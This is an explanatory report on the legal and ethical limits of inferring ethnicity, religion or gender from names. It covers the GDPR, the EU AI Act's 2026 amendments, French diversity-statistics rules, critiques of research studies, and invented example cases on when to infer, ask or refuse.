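In the UK, an inference about a protected trait is protected data even if it is wrong. The ICO gives the example of a social media company that infers users' political beliefs to target them with news and adverts, and says that Article 9 applies whether or not the inferences are correct. In the EU, the same Advocate General reasoned that protection depends on the risk a categorisation creates for the person, not on its accuracy. Such opinions do not bind the Court, but this one fits the Court's emphasis on effective protection.

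It would be strange if the law covered inferred traits only when the inference was correct. A company could then defend itself by showing that its tool was unreliable, and a man wrongly labelled Muslim would have to disclose his actual beliefs to find out whether he was protected.

Accuracy is a separate requirement from having an Article 9 condition. The ICO reminds organisations that they must not use inaccurate or irrelevant data to decide how to deal with people. A company that acts on a poor guess about ethnicity may therefore break both rules, and it needs an Article 9 condition even if its tool is excellent.

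### Access, correction and objection

A guess about an identifiable person is personal data, so that person can ask to see it. The GDPR generally requires organisations to tell people what data they hold about them. The right to ask is of limited use to people who don't know they have been classified, and few would think to ask a shop whether it has estimated their ethnicity.

Correcting an inferred trait is straightforward when it is recorded as a definite label. If a company records a Christian named Mohammed as Muslim, he can demand that it correct or delete the entry, though he may have to reveal something about his beliefs. If the company instead records a 90% probability that he is Muslim, it is less clear what he could correct. That figure might be accurate for people with his name as a group and still mislead anyone who uses it to judge him.

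A person can object to the use of an inferred trait without supplying the correct one. The GDPR gives people an absolute right to stop the use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose. For other uses that rest on an organisation's legitimate interests, the organisation can refuse the objection if it shows compelling reasons to continue.

These rights end once nobody can link the data to a person. CNIL's *Recommandation relative au traitement des données à caractère personnel* (2025), which covers workplace diversity surveys, gives the example of an employee who wants her answers deleted from a survey that did not record names. The contractor may first ask for her answers to a few questions to find her entry. Once the contractor has reduced everyone's answers to anonymous totals, she can no longer have hers removed.

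The same limit applies to a name-based audit that keeps only group totals. People can object before the analysis but not afterwards. Respecting their objections can also make the findings less reliable, because it introduces selection bias if members of one group object more often than others.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and, since February 2025, has banned systems that use biometric data to sort people individually by race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban has exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired datasets and for some police work.

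Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or fingerprint. A written name is not such a characteristic, so the ban covers a program that infers religion from photographs but not one that infers it from the names on a voter roll. The ICO counts handwritten signature analysis as a behavioural biometric technique under data protection law, but a typed name contains no information about a person's handwriting.

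Lawmakers defined the ban by the kind of evidence a system uses, and left inferences from names mainly to the GDPR. This distinction makes little sense from the point of view of someone at risk, because names can indicate religion or sect better than faces do, and voter rolls list millions of names.

Other parts of the Act can still apply. Software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness is usually "high-risk", whether or not it uses names, and its makers and users will have to meet extra requirements. The one-line rule for surnames ending in -ian or -yan is probably not an AI system, because the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 9 of the GDPR would still apply to it.

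#### The amendments of 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the high-risk requirements will now start in 2027 and 2028. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the amendments also added bans, effective December 2, 2026, on AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented and on child sexual abuse material. Neither ban covers guesses from names, so these remain outside the Act's list of banned practices.

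A third change matters more for audits. An employer needs data on ethnicity to check whether its software rejects more applicants from one ethnic group, but Article 9 normally prohibits using such data. The original Act let the makers of high-risk systems use special category data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the makers and users of other AI systems. Its example is a risk-scoring tool that wrongly keeps some groups from getting public permits.

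The permission is narrow. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the European Commission wanted to allow such processing wherever it was "necessary", but that the Parliament and member states restored the requirement that it be strictly necessary. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had asked for this in January. The first condition in the new Article 4a is that using other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*). The original Act's safeguards still apply, including limits on access and a duty to delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

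An auditor could argue that this permission covers ethnicity inferred from names, since the inferred labels are special category data. The argument is strongest where nobody can ask the people affected. It is weaker where applicants would willingly state their ethnicity, or where the tool is too inaccurate to reveal the bias and so is hardly necessary. An organisation cannot use the permission to add ethnicity scores for marketing.

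A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process on July 1, 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### How France measures discrimination

French law restricts the use of ethnic and racial categories more than most countries' laws do. Article 1 of the constitution guarantees equality without distinction of origin, race or religion. On November 15, 2007, the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation, ruled that studies of diversity may not be based on people's ethnic origin or race. In a commentary quoted in Vie publique's *Faut-il élaborer des statistiques ethniques ?*, the Council added that researchers could use objective data such as names, geographic origin or previous nationality, and subjective data such as a sense of belonging, but could not define a set of ethno-racial categories in advance.

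The CNIL has turned this into sample questions for employers. An employer may ask where employees were born, what nationality they had at birth, and whether they think others perceive them as coming from, for example, Africa or Asia. It may not ask which ethnic group or race they belong to. Employees must give explicit consent before answering questions about sensitive matters, including how others perceive their origin. The employer may use the results only for collective measures, never for a decision about an individual, even a favourable one.

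#### Birthplace and names

In their 2012 guide, the CNIL and Défenseur des droits do not consider birthplace, nationality, address or language to be sensitive data, though an employer must justify collecting them. They do consider analysing a name to determine origin to be sensitive processing, however broad the groups in the published results.

Birthplace is the easier measure to use lawfully, but it misses many of the people at risk. A woman born in Lyon to Algerian parents counts as born in France, while a recruiter may reject her because of her name. The guide therefore accepts names as a useful indicator on three conditions:

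- The analysis must take account of other explanations, such as age, qualifications and experience.
- The employer may use the names only for statistics about discrimination, without creating ethno-racial categories.
- The employer must keep the data confidential, publish only anonymous results, and tell people about the study and their right to object.

In this approach, a name stands for a perceived attribute. The guide describes names as triggers for stereotypes, not as reliable evidence of where somebody comes from, which avoids the worst of the validity problem that Gautam and colleagues raise. The approach also limits what names can measure. Many people from the French Caribbean have ordinary French names, so an analysis of names would miss discrimination against them based on skin colour.

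In the guide's invented example, recruiters reject 85% of CVs from applicants of supposed "extra-European" origin and 70% of CVs from similarly qualified applicants of supposed "European" origin. There is also a gap at telephone interviews. At face-to-face interviews, the rejection rates are 60% and 65% respectively. An employer with these figures would know to examine how staff sort CVs and conduct telephone interviews.

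The prohibition on ethno-racial categories restricts less in practice than it seems to. Auditors still have to categorize each name as "European" or "extra-European." AFMD's *Support de présentation de la séquence ISM Corum*, a presentation for diversity managers, describes linking each first name to the region where it is most used, using a frequency table labeled by place instead of race.

#### Surnames as evidence in court

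A French court case shows why names can be useful in investigating discrimination. A man of North African origin who had temped for a company several times was turned down for a permanent job there. France's equality body at the time, the HALDE, looked at 288 people the company had hired between 2000 and 2006. All were French nationals, but only two had surnames of North African origin. At the site concerned, none of the 43 people hired for permanent skilled jobs over 19 months had such a surname.

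In December 2011 France's highest civil court accepted these figures as grounds for presuming discrimination, which in civil cases means the employer has to justify its decision. Comparing nationalities would have revealed nothing, since everyone hired was French. The count does not show how many qualified people with North African surnames had applied, so it is better suited to shifting the burden of proof than to measuring the size of the bias.

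France still lacks much of the data needed to show how common such cases are. *Lutter contre les discriminations* (Défenseur des droits, 2024) calls for public statisticians to collect more information about groups exposed to discrimination and their experiences of it.

### Gaps in the protection

#### Research

The GDPR allows researchers to use special category data if a law provides a basis for it. The AI Act does not apply to systems developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). These exemptions make sense for a study that publishes only group totals. But a university team can train a model to recognise religious sects and post it online for others to check. The AI Act exemption does not cover someone who downloads the model to target people, but that person already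 has the model by the time the Act applies to them.

#### Public records

Data protection law can restrict the analysis of public records. Article 9 of the GDPR allows the use of sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public", but Chambers' *Protection of natural persons with regard to the processing of personal data* explains that this depends on what the person intended. A voter who joins the electoral roll has not chosen to announce a religion, and the authorities publish the roll, so the exception offers little protection to someone who sorts the roll by sect. Enforcement is difficult because people in any country can copy a roll from the web, including people whom European regulators cannot reach. The GDPR also does not protect the dead, so it leaves historians free to classify many of the names in older archives.

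#### Tools on a private laptop

The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, and the AI Act places no duties on people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Neither law therefore restricts someone who guesses the origins of their wedding guests' surnames. The GDPR should apply, however, to an extremist who compiles a list of local Muslims to harass them, because that is unlikely to count as a household activity.

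The law is harder to enforce against private individuals. The ICO could audit the Conservatives because they are a registered party, but it has no comparable way to discover what someone runs on a private laptop. The people on the list have a right to see it and to object, but they would first have to learn that it exists and who holds it.

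## When to infer, when to ask and when to refuse

The law permits many uses of name-based inference, including most guesses about gender, so the decision often falls to whoever holds the list of names. Lockhart et al. and Gautam et al. have published advice on how to make it.

### Two sets of advice

Lockhart and colleagues recommend five principles:

- Refuse when the inference isn't justified. Researchers rarely infer sexuality, disability or class from names, however useful the information would be, and Lockhart and colleagues think guesses about gender and race are seldom better justified.
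- Match the method to the question. Names suit studies of how others perceive people, but not studies of identity or legal status.
- Use local knowledge. In Indramayu, a district of Indonesia, parents choose among Javanese, Indonesian and Arabic names, and their choice is a strong sign of how religious they are. Researchers used this to build a model that works there but would fail in many other places.
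- Study only groups that the tool labels accurately. One study of journals' decisions compared authors with East Asian names to authors with British-origin names, and did not try to separate Black from White Americans.
- Report totals instead of individual labels, and check them by surveying some of the people in the data.

Gautam and colleagues offer questions instead of rules, starting with whether a project studies names or the people who bear them, and which aspect of either. They then ask which place, period and culture the names come from, and whether the project needs software at all, since interviews or case studies may give better evidence. They also ask who could be harmed, who gains power from the work and, finally, whether the project is still worth doing. By then a team may have bought the data and written the code, so it makes sense to ask the last question at the start too,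 where Lockhart and colleagues place the option to refuse.

Lockhart and colleagues would accept a name-based estimate of how many sociology authors are men if a survey had measured its error. Gautam and colleagues seem to disagree, since they call it unacceptable to present results about real people based solely on what their names suggest about identity. But an estimate corrected by a survey does not rest solely on names, so the practical difference may be small.

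### Where the principles conflict

The advice to study only accurately labelled groups can exclude the people a diversity study is about. The best race tool in the survey by Lockhart and colleagues misclassified most Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African scholars. A university that dropped every group with a high error rate could not report how many of its researchers were Black. Combining attributes excludes more groups. Tools infer Chinese scholars' race accurately enough, but not Chinese women's gender, so the study of journals' decisions could not simply have added a comparison of men and women.

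Lockhart and colleagues accept that their advice rules out some questions. The advice works for choosing a question before collecting data. Using it afterwards to justify deleting difficult names produces selection bias, and a report on "our staff" becomes a report on staff with easily classified names. If a question concerns people whom the tool labels badly, the researcher should ask them directly or drop the question.

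The preference for totals conflicts with the advice to study perception, because a researcher testing whether editors treat similar papers differently has to attach a perceived ethnicity to each paper. Lockhart and colleagues warn against using inferred gender this way in a statistical model, because errors vary with race, disability and sexuality. Their warning applies to labels meant to record a person's identity. If an editor reads a Black author named Smith as White, "White" is the correct label for a study of that editor's perceptions. Such a study can use individual labels but does not need to publish them.

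Local knowledge can also strengthen the case for refusing. A model that accurately infers religiosity in one known district is useful to sociologists, but it would be even more useful to someone who wanted to find and punish devout people.

### The alternatives to guessing

| Alternative | Main cost | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people | Finding contact details and running a survey | Those who answer may differ from those who don't |
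| Link to self-reported records | Getting permission and secure access | Some people are missing from the records or hard to match |
| Hire raters | Paying for time spent on each person | Raters may see people differently from how they see themselves |
| Leave the attribute out | Nothing to collect | Any disparity stays hidden |

#### Asking

Asking gives the best evidence of identity, but most people don't reply. Lockhart and colleagues sent up to two reminders and got answers from 14% of the authors they emailed. Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2026), in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, needed about a minute of each computer science professor's time, but only 15% responded.

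Suppose a researcher emails 10,000 authors and 1,500 reply, 40% of them women. If women make up 30% of those who did not reply, the share of women among all 10,000 is 31.5%, but the researcher could not tell this from the replies alone.

A researcher can check for this problem by running the same tool on the names of people who replied and people who didn't, and seeing whether one group has a larger share of women's names. In the computer science study, about a quarter of respondents did not identify as men, while the researchers labelled close to 20% of all professors as women, so women were probably somewhat more likely to reply. The survey can also reveal the tool's errors, so a researcher who can afford a small survey can use both methods.

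#### Giving up names as a proxy

In *Reflections on Gender Analyses of Bibliographic Corpora*, Mihaljević, Tullney and colleagues (2019) reached a stricter conclusion after some of them had used names to study about 150,000 mathematicians. They argue that analyses of publications can include people of every gender only if researchers stop using names and photographs as proxies and let authors state their own gender.

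Mihaljević and colleagues also explain why asking authors their gender is hard. Publication records often give an email address only for the head of a research group, and the legal position on using these addresses is unclear. Each new study would need another survey. A permanent service where authors could record their gender would avoid the repetition, but some organisation would have to run it, and authors would take a long time to adopt it. Mihaljević and colleagues therefore do not call for an end to all studies that infer gender from names, but want researchers to have a good reason for each one and to weigh what it reveals about inequality against the harm of reinforcing two fixed categories.

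Their own work shows that asking can also supply information missing from publication records. They had found that women published less often in top mathematics journals, but they could not tell from the records whether women submitted fewer papers or journals rejected more of them. A preliminary analysis of a later survey of scientists found that women and men reported similar submission habits.

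Nobody can ask an author who died in 1985, which is an obvious objection to Mihaljević and colleagues, but it does not justify guessing the gender of people who published last year. Even for dead authors, there is often better evidence than a name. Obituaries and university records may show how they described themselves. A researcher could look up a few hundred authors in these records to estimate the errors of a name-based tool, though the records favour the famous. The tool's name table should also come from the decades when the authors were born.

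Gautam and colleagues warn against applying modern Western identity categories to historical people without acknowledging the difference in context. A historian can address this concern by writing about "authors with names then given mostly to women", which claims no more than the names support.

#### Linking to records

Sometimes another organisation has already asked people about their gender or ethnicity. Pipal and colleagues could measure many kinds of error because North Carolina's voter file records each voter's own answer about race. Hengel, Sevilla and Smith (2024), in *Measuring research quality in a more inclusive way*, used official records of British university staff to study research assessment. They found more diverse departments tended to score lower on narrow measures of published work but higher on the impact of their research and the quality of the research environment.

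According to Dong and Wang, guessing can be unjustified when linking records is an alternative. But people who have changed their names are harder to match, and staff who told an employer their ethnicity for equality monitoring may not want a stranger to reuse the answer.

#### Hiring raters

Raters suit studies of perception if they see what the decision-maker saw. Dong and Wang give the example of a woman named Alex, whom people might take for a man if they read her name but for a woman if they saw her. Photographs would therefore be the wrong evidence for a study of how recruiters read names on CVs.

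People who label gender by hand can also use knowledge that software lacks. Santamaría and Mihaljević describe a study of more than 2,500 publications by Iranian authors in which researchers assigned gender manually, using internet searches and a list of Iranian academics. Familiarity with Iranian names helped greatly, but the method would be too slow for millions of authors.

### UK research communities

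Two recent studies took many of the recommended precautions. In *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities*, Gök and Macmillan (2026) measured the make-up of 1,848 communities, each comprising the researchers in one subject area at one university. They took 535,456 people from a public database of publications and used NamSor to infer their gender and country of origin. They judged it infeasible to ask everyone, and official staff records cannot be freely republished or consistently linked to publications.

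They discarded gender labels with a probability below 0.66, which left 61,831 people without a gender label. Similar rules left 44,847 without an origin label. They published only community-level figures, including the share of people without a label, and they tell users to interpret the results as signals in names, not as nationality or gender identity.

Gök and Macmillan also reduced the effect of confusing similar countries by using main indices that account for how alike the origins are. On such an index, a department with one origin scores 1, and a department split evenly between two completely different origins scores 2. Suppose half of a department is Uruguayan and half Argentine, and the tool labels everyone Argentine. A simple count of origins falls from two to one. If the index treats the two countries as 90% alike, the true score is only 1.05, so the error lowers it by just 0.05.

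This does not settle what "origin" means. By this measure, 57.5% of researchers were of non-UK origin, and the tool would probably put many British-born people named Patel in that group. The label is reasonable if it means ancestry, as Gök and Macmillan intend, but a university that used it to measure international recruitment would repeat the Labour Party's mistake in Auckland.

Gök and Macmillan's name-based gender labels gave a female share of 39.4%, compared with 47.0% in official staff records. They say this is consistent with the difference in populations, since their data cover everyone who published, including doctoral students, and not only employed staff. But missing or wrong labels could also have contributed. Missing labels alone cannot explain the whole gap, because even if everyone without a label were a woman, the share would rise only to about 46%. The reported share of missing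 labels also excludes 82,402 authors removed earlier for unusable names, almost always because the database had only initials.

Surveying half a million people was impractical, but surveying a few thousand might have distinguished between these explanations. The study published totals, as advised, but skipped the recommended step of checking them with the people concerned.

Publishing only totals did not fully protect individuals. In seven communities of six people or fewer, everyone with a gender label had the same one, so the published share reveals each person's label. Lockhart and colleagues omitted groups of fewer than ten from their results, partly to protect privacy, and the same rule would have prevented these disclosures.

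Even with perfect labels, the choice of diversity index would matter. In *Measuring cultural and ethnic diversity in research and innovation*, Gök, Macmillan and colleagues (2026) tested the method on British universities and found that the results remained sensitive to methodological choices. They report that changing the index can even reverse the direction of an estimated relationship between diversity and research outcomes.

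### Computer science coauthors

Barnes and colleagues studied collaboration among 5,670 professors in American computer science departments. They tried nine name-based tools, four for gender and five for race, and used four of them in their final method. The method accepts a tool's label if its confidence score is high enough. Otherwise it uses the race or gender that a student recorded after looking at the professor's photograph. It requires a higher score to assign a gender to an East Asian name.

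Two students rated the same 283 professors and agreed on race for 89% and on gender for all but one. Because both students could have been wrong, Barnes and colleagues compared the final labels with the survey answers. The labels matched the answers of 98% of respondents on gender and 92% on race. The researchers had used the same answers to tune the method, which may have raised these figures, although they also cross-validated the race labels.

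The 92% is an average dominated by White, East Asian and Indian professors. The method often labelled Black and Middle Eastern professors White. These errors matter because the main racial finding is that minority professors are less central in the network, meaning more coauthorship links separate them from their colleagues. If the errors for Black and Middle Eastern professors are unrelated to how they collaborate, the measured gap is smaller than the real one. Better overall accuracy would not help much unless it came from these groups.

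Barnes and colleagues caution that their labels describe groups in the population and not how particular people identify. Such labels suit a comparison of averages but are less suited to the remedy the study simulates, a fellowship that would pair minority researchers at lower-ranked universities with colleagues at top ones. A real fellowship would have to ask applicants about their race, since someone could lose a place because of a wrong label.

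The caveat also does little for non-binary professors. The name-based tools cannot return that label, so all 13 people labelled non-binary must have got it from the student raters. The raters' form had a single option for "Non-Binary / Uncertain", so a professor could have been labelled non-binary only because a rater was unsure about a photograph.

The researchers published the network without names but described each professor separately. Because coauthorship is public, somebody could recognise a professor from the pattern of collaborators. The survey's consent form acknowledged that the answers could not be truly anonymous for this reason.

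### Three requests

The following cases are invented.

#### A citation study

A researcher has 50,000 economics papers published since 1970 and wants to know whether women are cited less than men. The researcher should either infer authors' gender from their names or ask them, depending on the exact question.

Names are appropriate evidence for studying whether economists cite a paper less when they think its author is a woman. The researcher should have economists rate a sample of the names, with "can't tell" as an option, and test the software against those ratings. Names rated "can't tell", which will include many romanised Chinese names, should stay in the study as a separate group.

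If the question is whether women receive fewer citations, regardless of what gender readers assumed they were, the researcher should survey living authors about their gender and use their answers to compare citations. For authors who have died, biographical records can supply a smaller sample. Guessing the gender of the remaining authors would reintroduce errors, and there is no validated estimator for gender to correct them. The researcher should not publish a list of authors with inferred genders in either version of the study.

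#### A lender's internal audit

An American bank generally may not ask car loan applicants their race. If it wants to know whether Black customers pay more for these loans than White customers with similar finances, inferring race is justified under certain conditions.

The bank should first look for self-reported data. Some of its car loan customers may also have mortgages with it, and mortgage lenders record race. If the law allows the bank to reuse those records, it can check its estimates for these customers against them. It should not limit its study to these customers, because people with mortgages tend to be better off than other borrowers.

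For everyone else, the bank should estimate the gap from BISG probabilities with a method that suits how prices are set, because assigning each customer to a single group can badly understate or exaggerate the gap. It should keep customers with ambiguous names such as Smith, because dropping them would remove most of the Black customers whose treatment the audit is meant to examine.

The bank should also decide in advance how large a gap would lead it to change its pricing. The probabilities should go only to the audit team, which should delete them afterwards. Any request to attach them to customer accounts should be refused, even if the purpose is to offer minority customers a discount, because the bank would be using an estimate about a group to make decisions about individuals.

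#### An app that says "Mr" or "Ms"

The developer of a shopping app wants to guess each user's gender from their first name so that its messages can begin "Dear Mr" or "Dear Ms". The developer should not build this feature.

Inferring gender to choose a title for an app's users brings little benefit, and the errors affect those users directly. If the 4.6% error rate that Lockhart and colleagues measured for Genderize.io held for a million users, the app would address 46,000 people wrongly, and Chinese women far more often than most. A confidence threshold would reduce the errors, but the app would still address non-binary users by the wrong title. None of the arguments for inference apply, because the app is not being used to detect discrimination and its users are easy to ask.

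European law also gives developers reason to avoid this. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) summarises a ruling on SNCF Connect, a French railway company that made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when buying tickets online. The Court held that collecting a title is not objectively indispensable for selling tickets, particularly when the purpose is to personalise marketing. ILGA-Europe's *Joint statement welcoming CJEU judgment to halt unlawful gender title collection* reports that the association that brought the case represented 64 people, and that the Court recognised a possible risk of discrimination based on gender identity.

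The case concerned requiring people to state their title rather than inferring it. But if personalised marketing is too weak a reason to require a title, it seems unlikely to justify assigning one without asking.

The Court said the railway could use inclusive greetings instead, according to European Interest's *European Court rules asking train customers to reveal their gender identity violates*. The app can do the same with "Hello Andrea Rossi". In French, "dear" is *cher* for a man and *chère* for a woman, but "Bonjour" works for everyone. If some users want a title, the developer can add an optional field with several choices and leave it blank by default.
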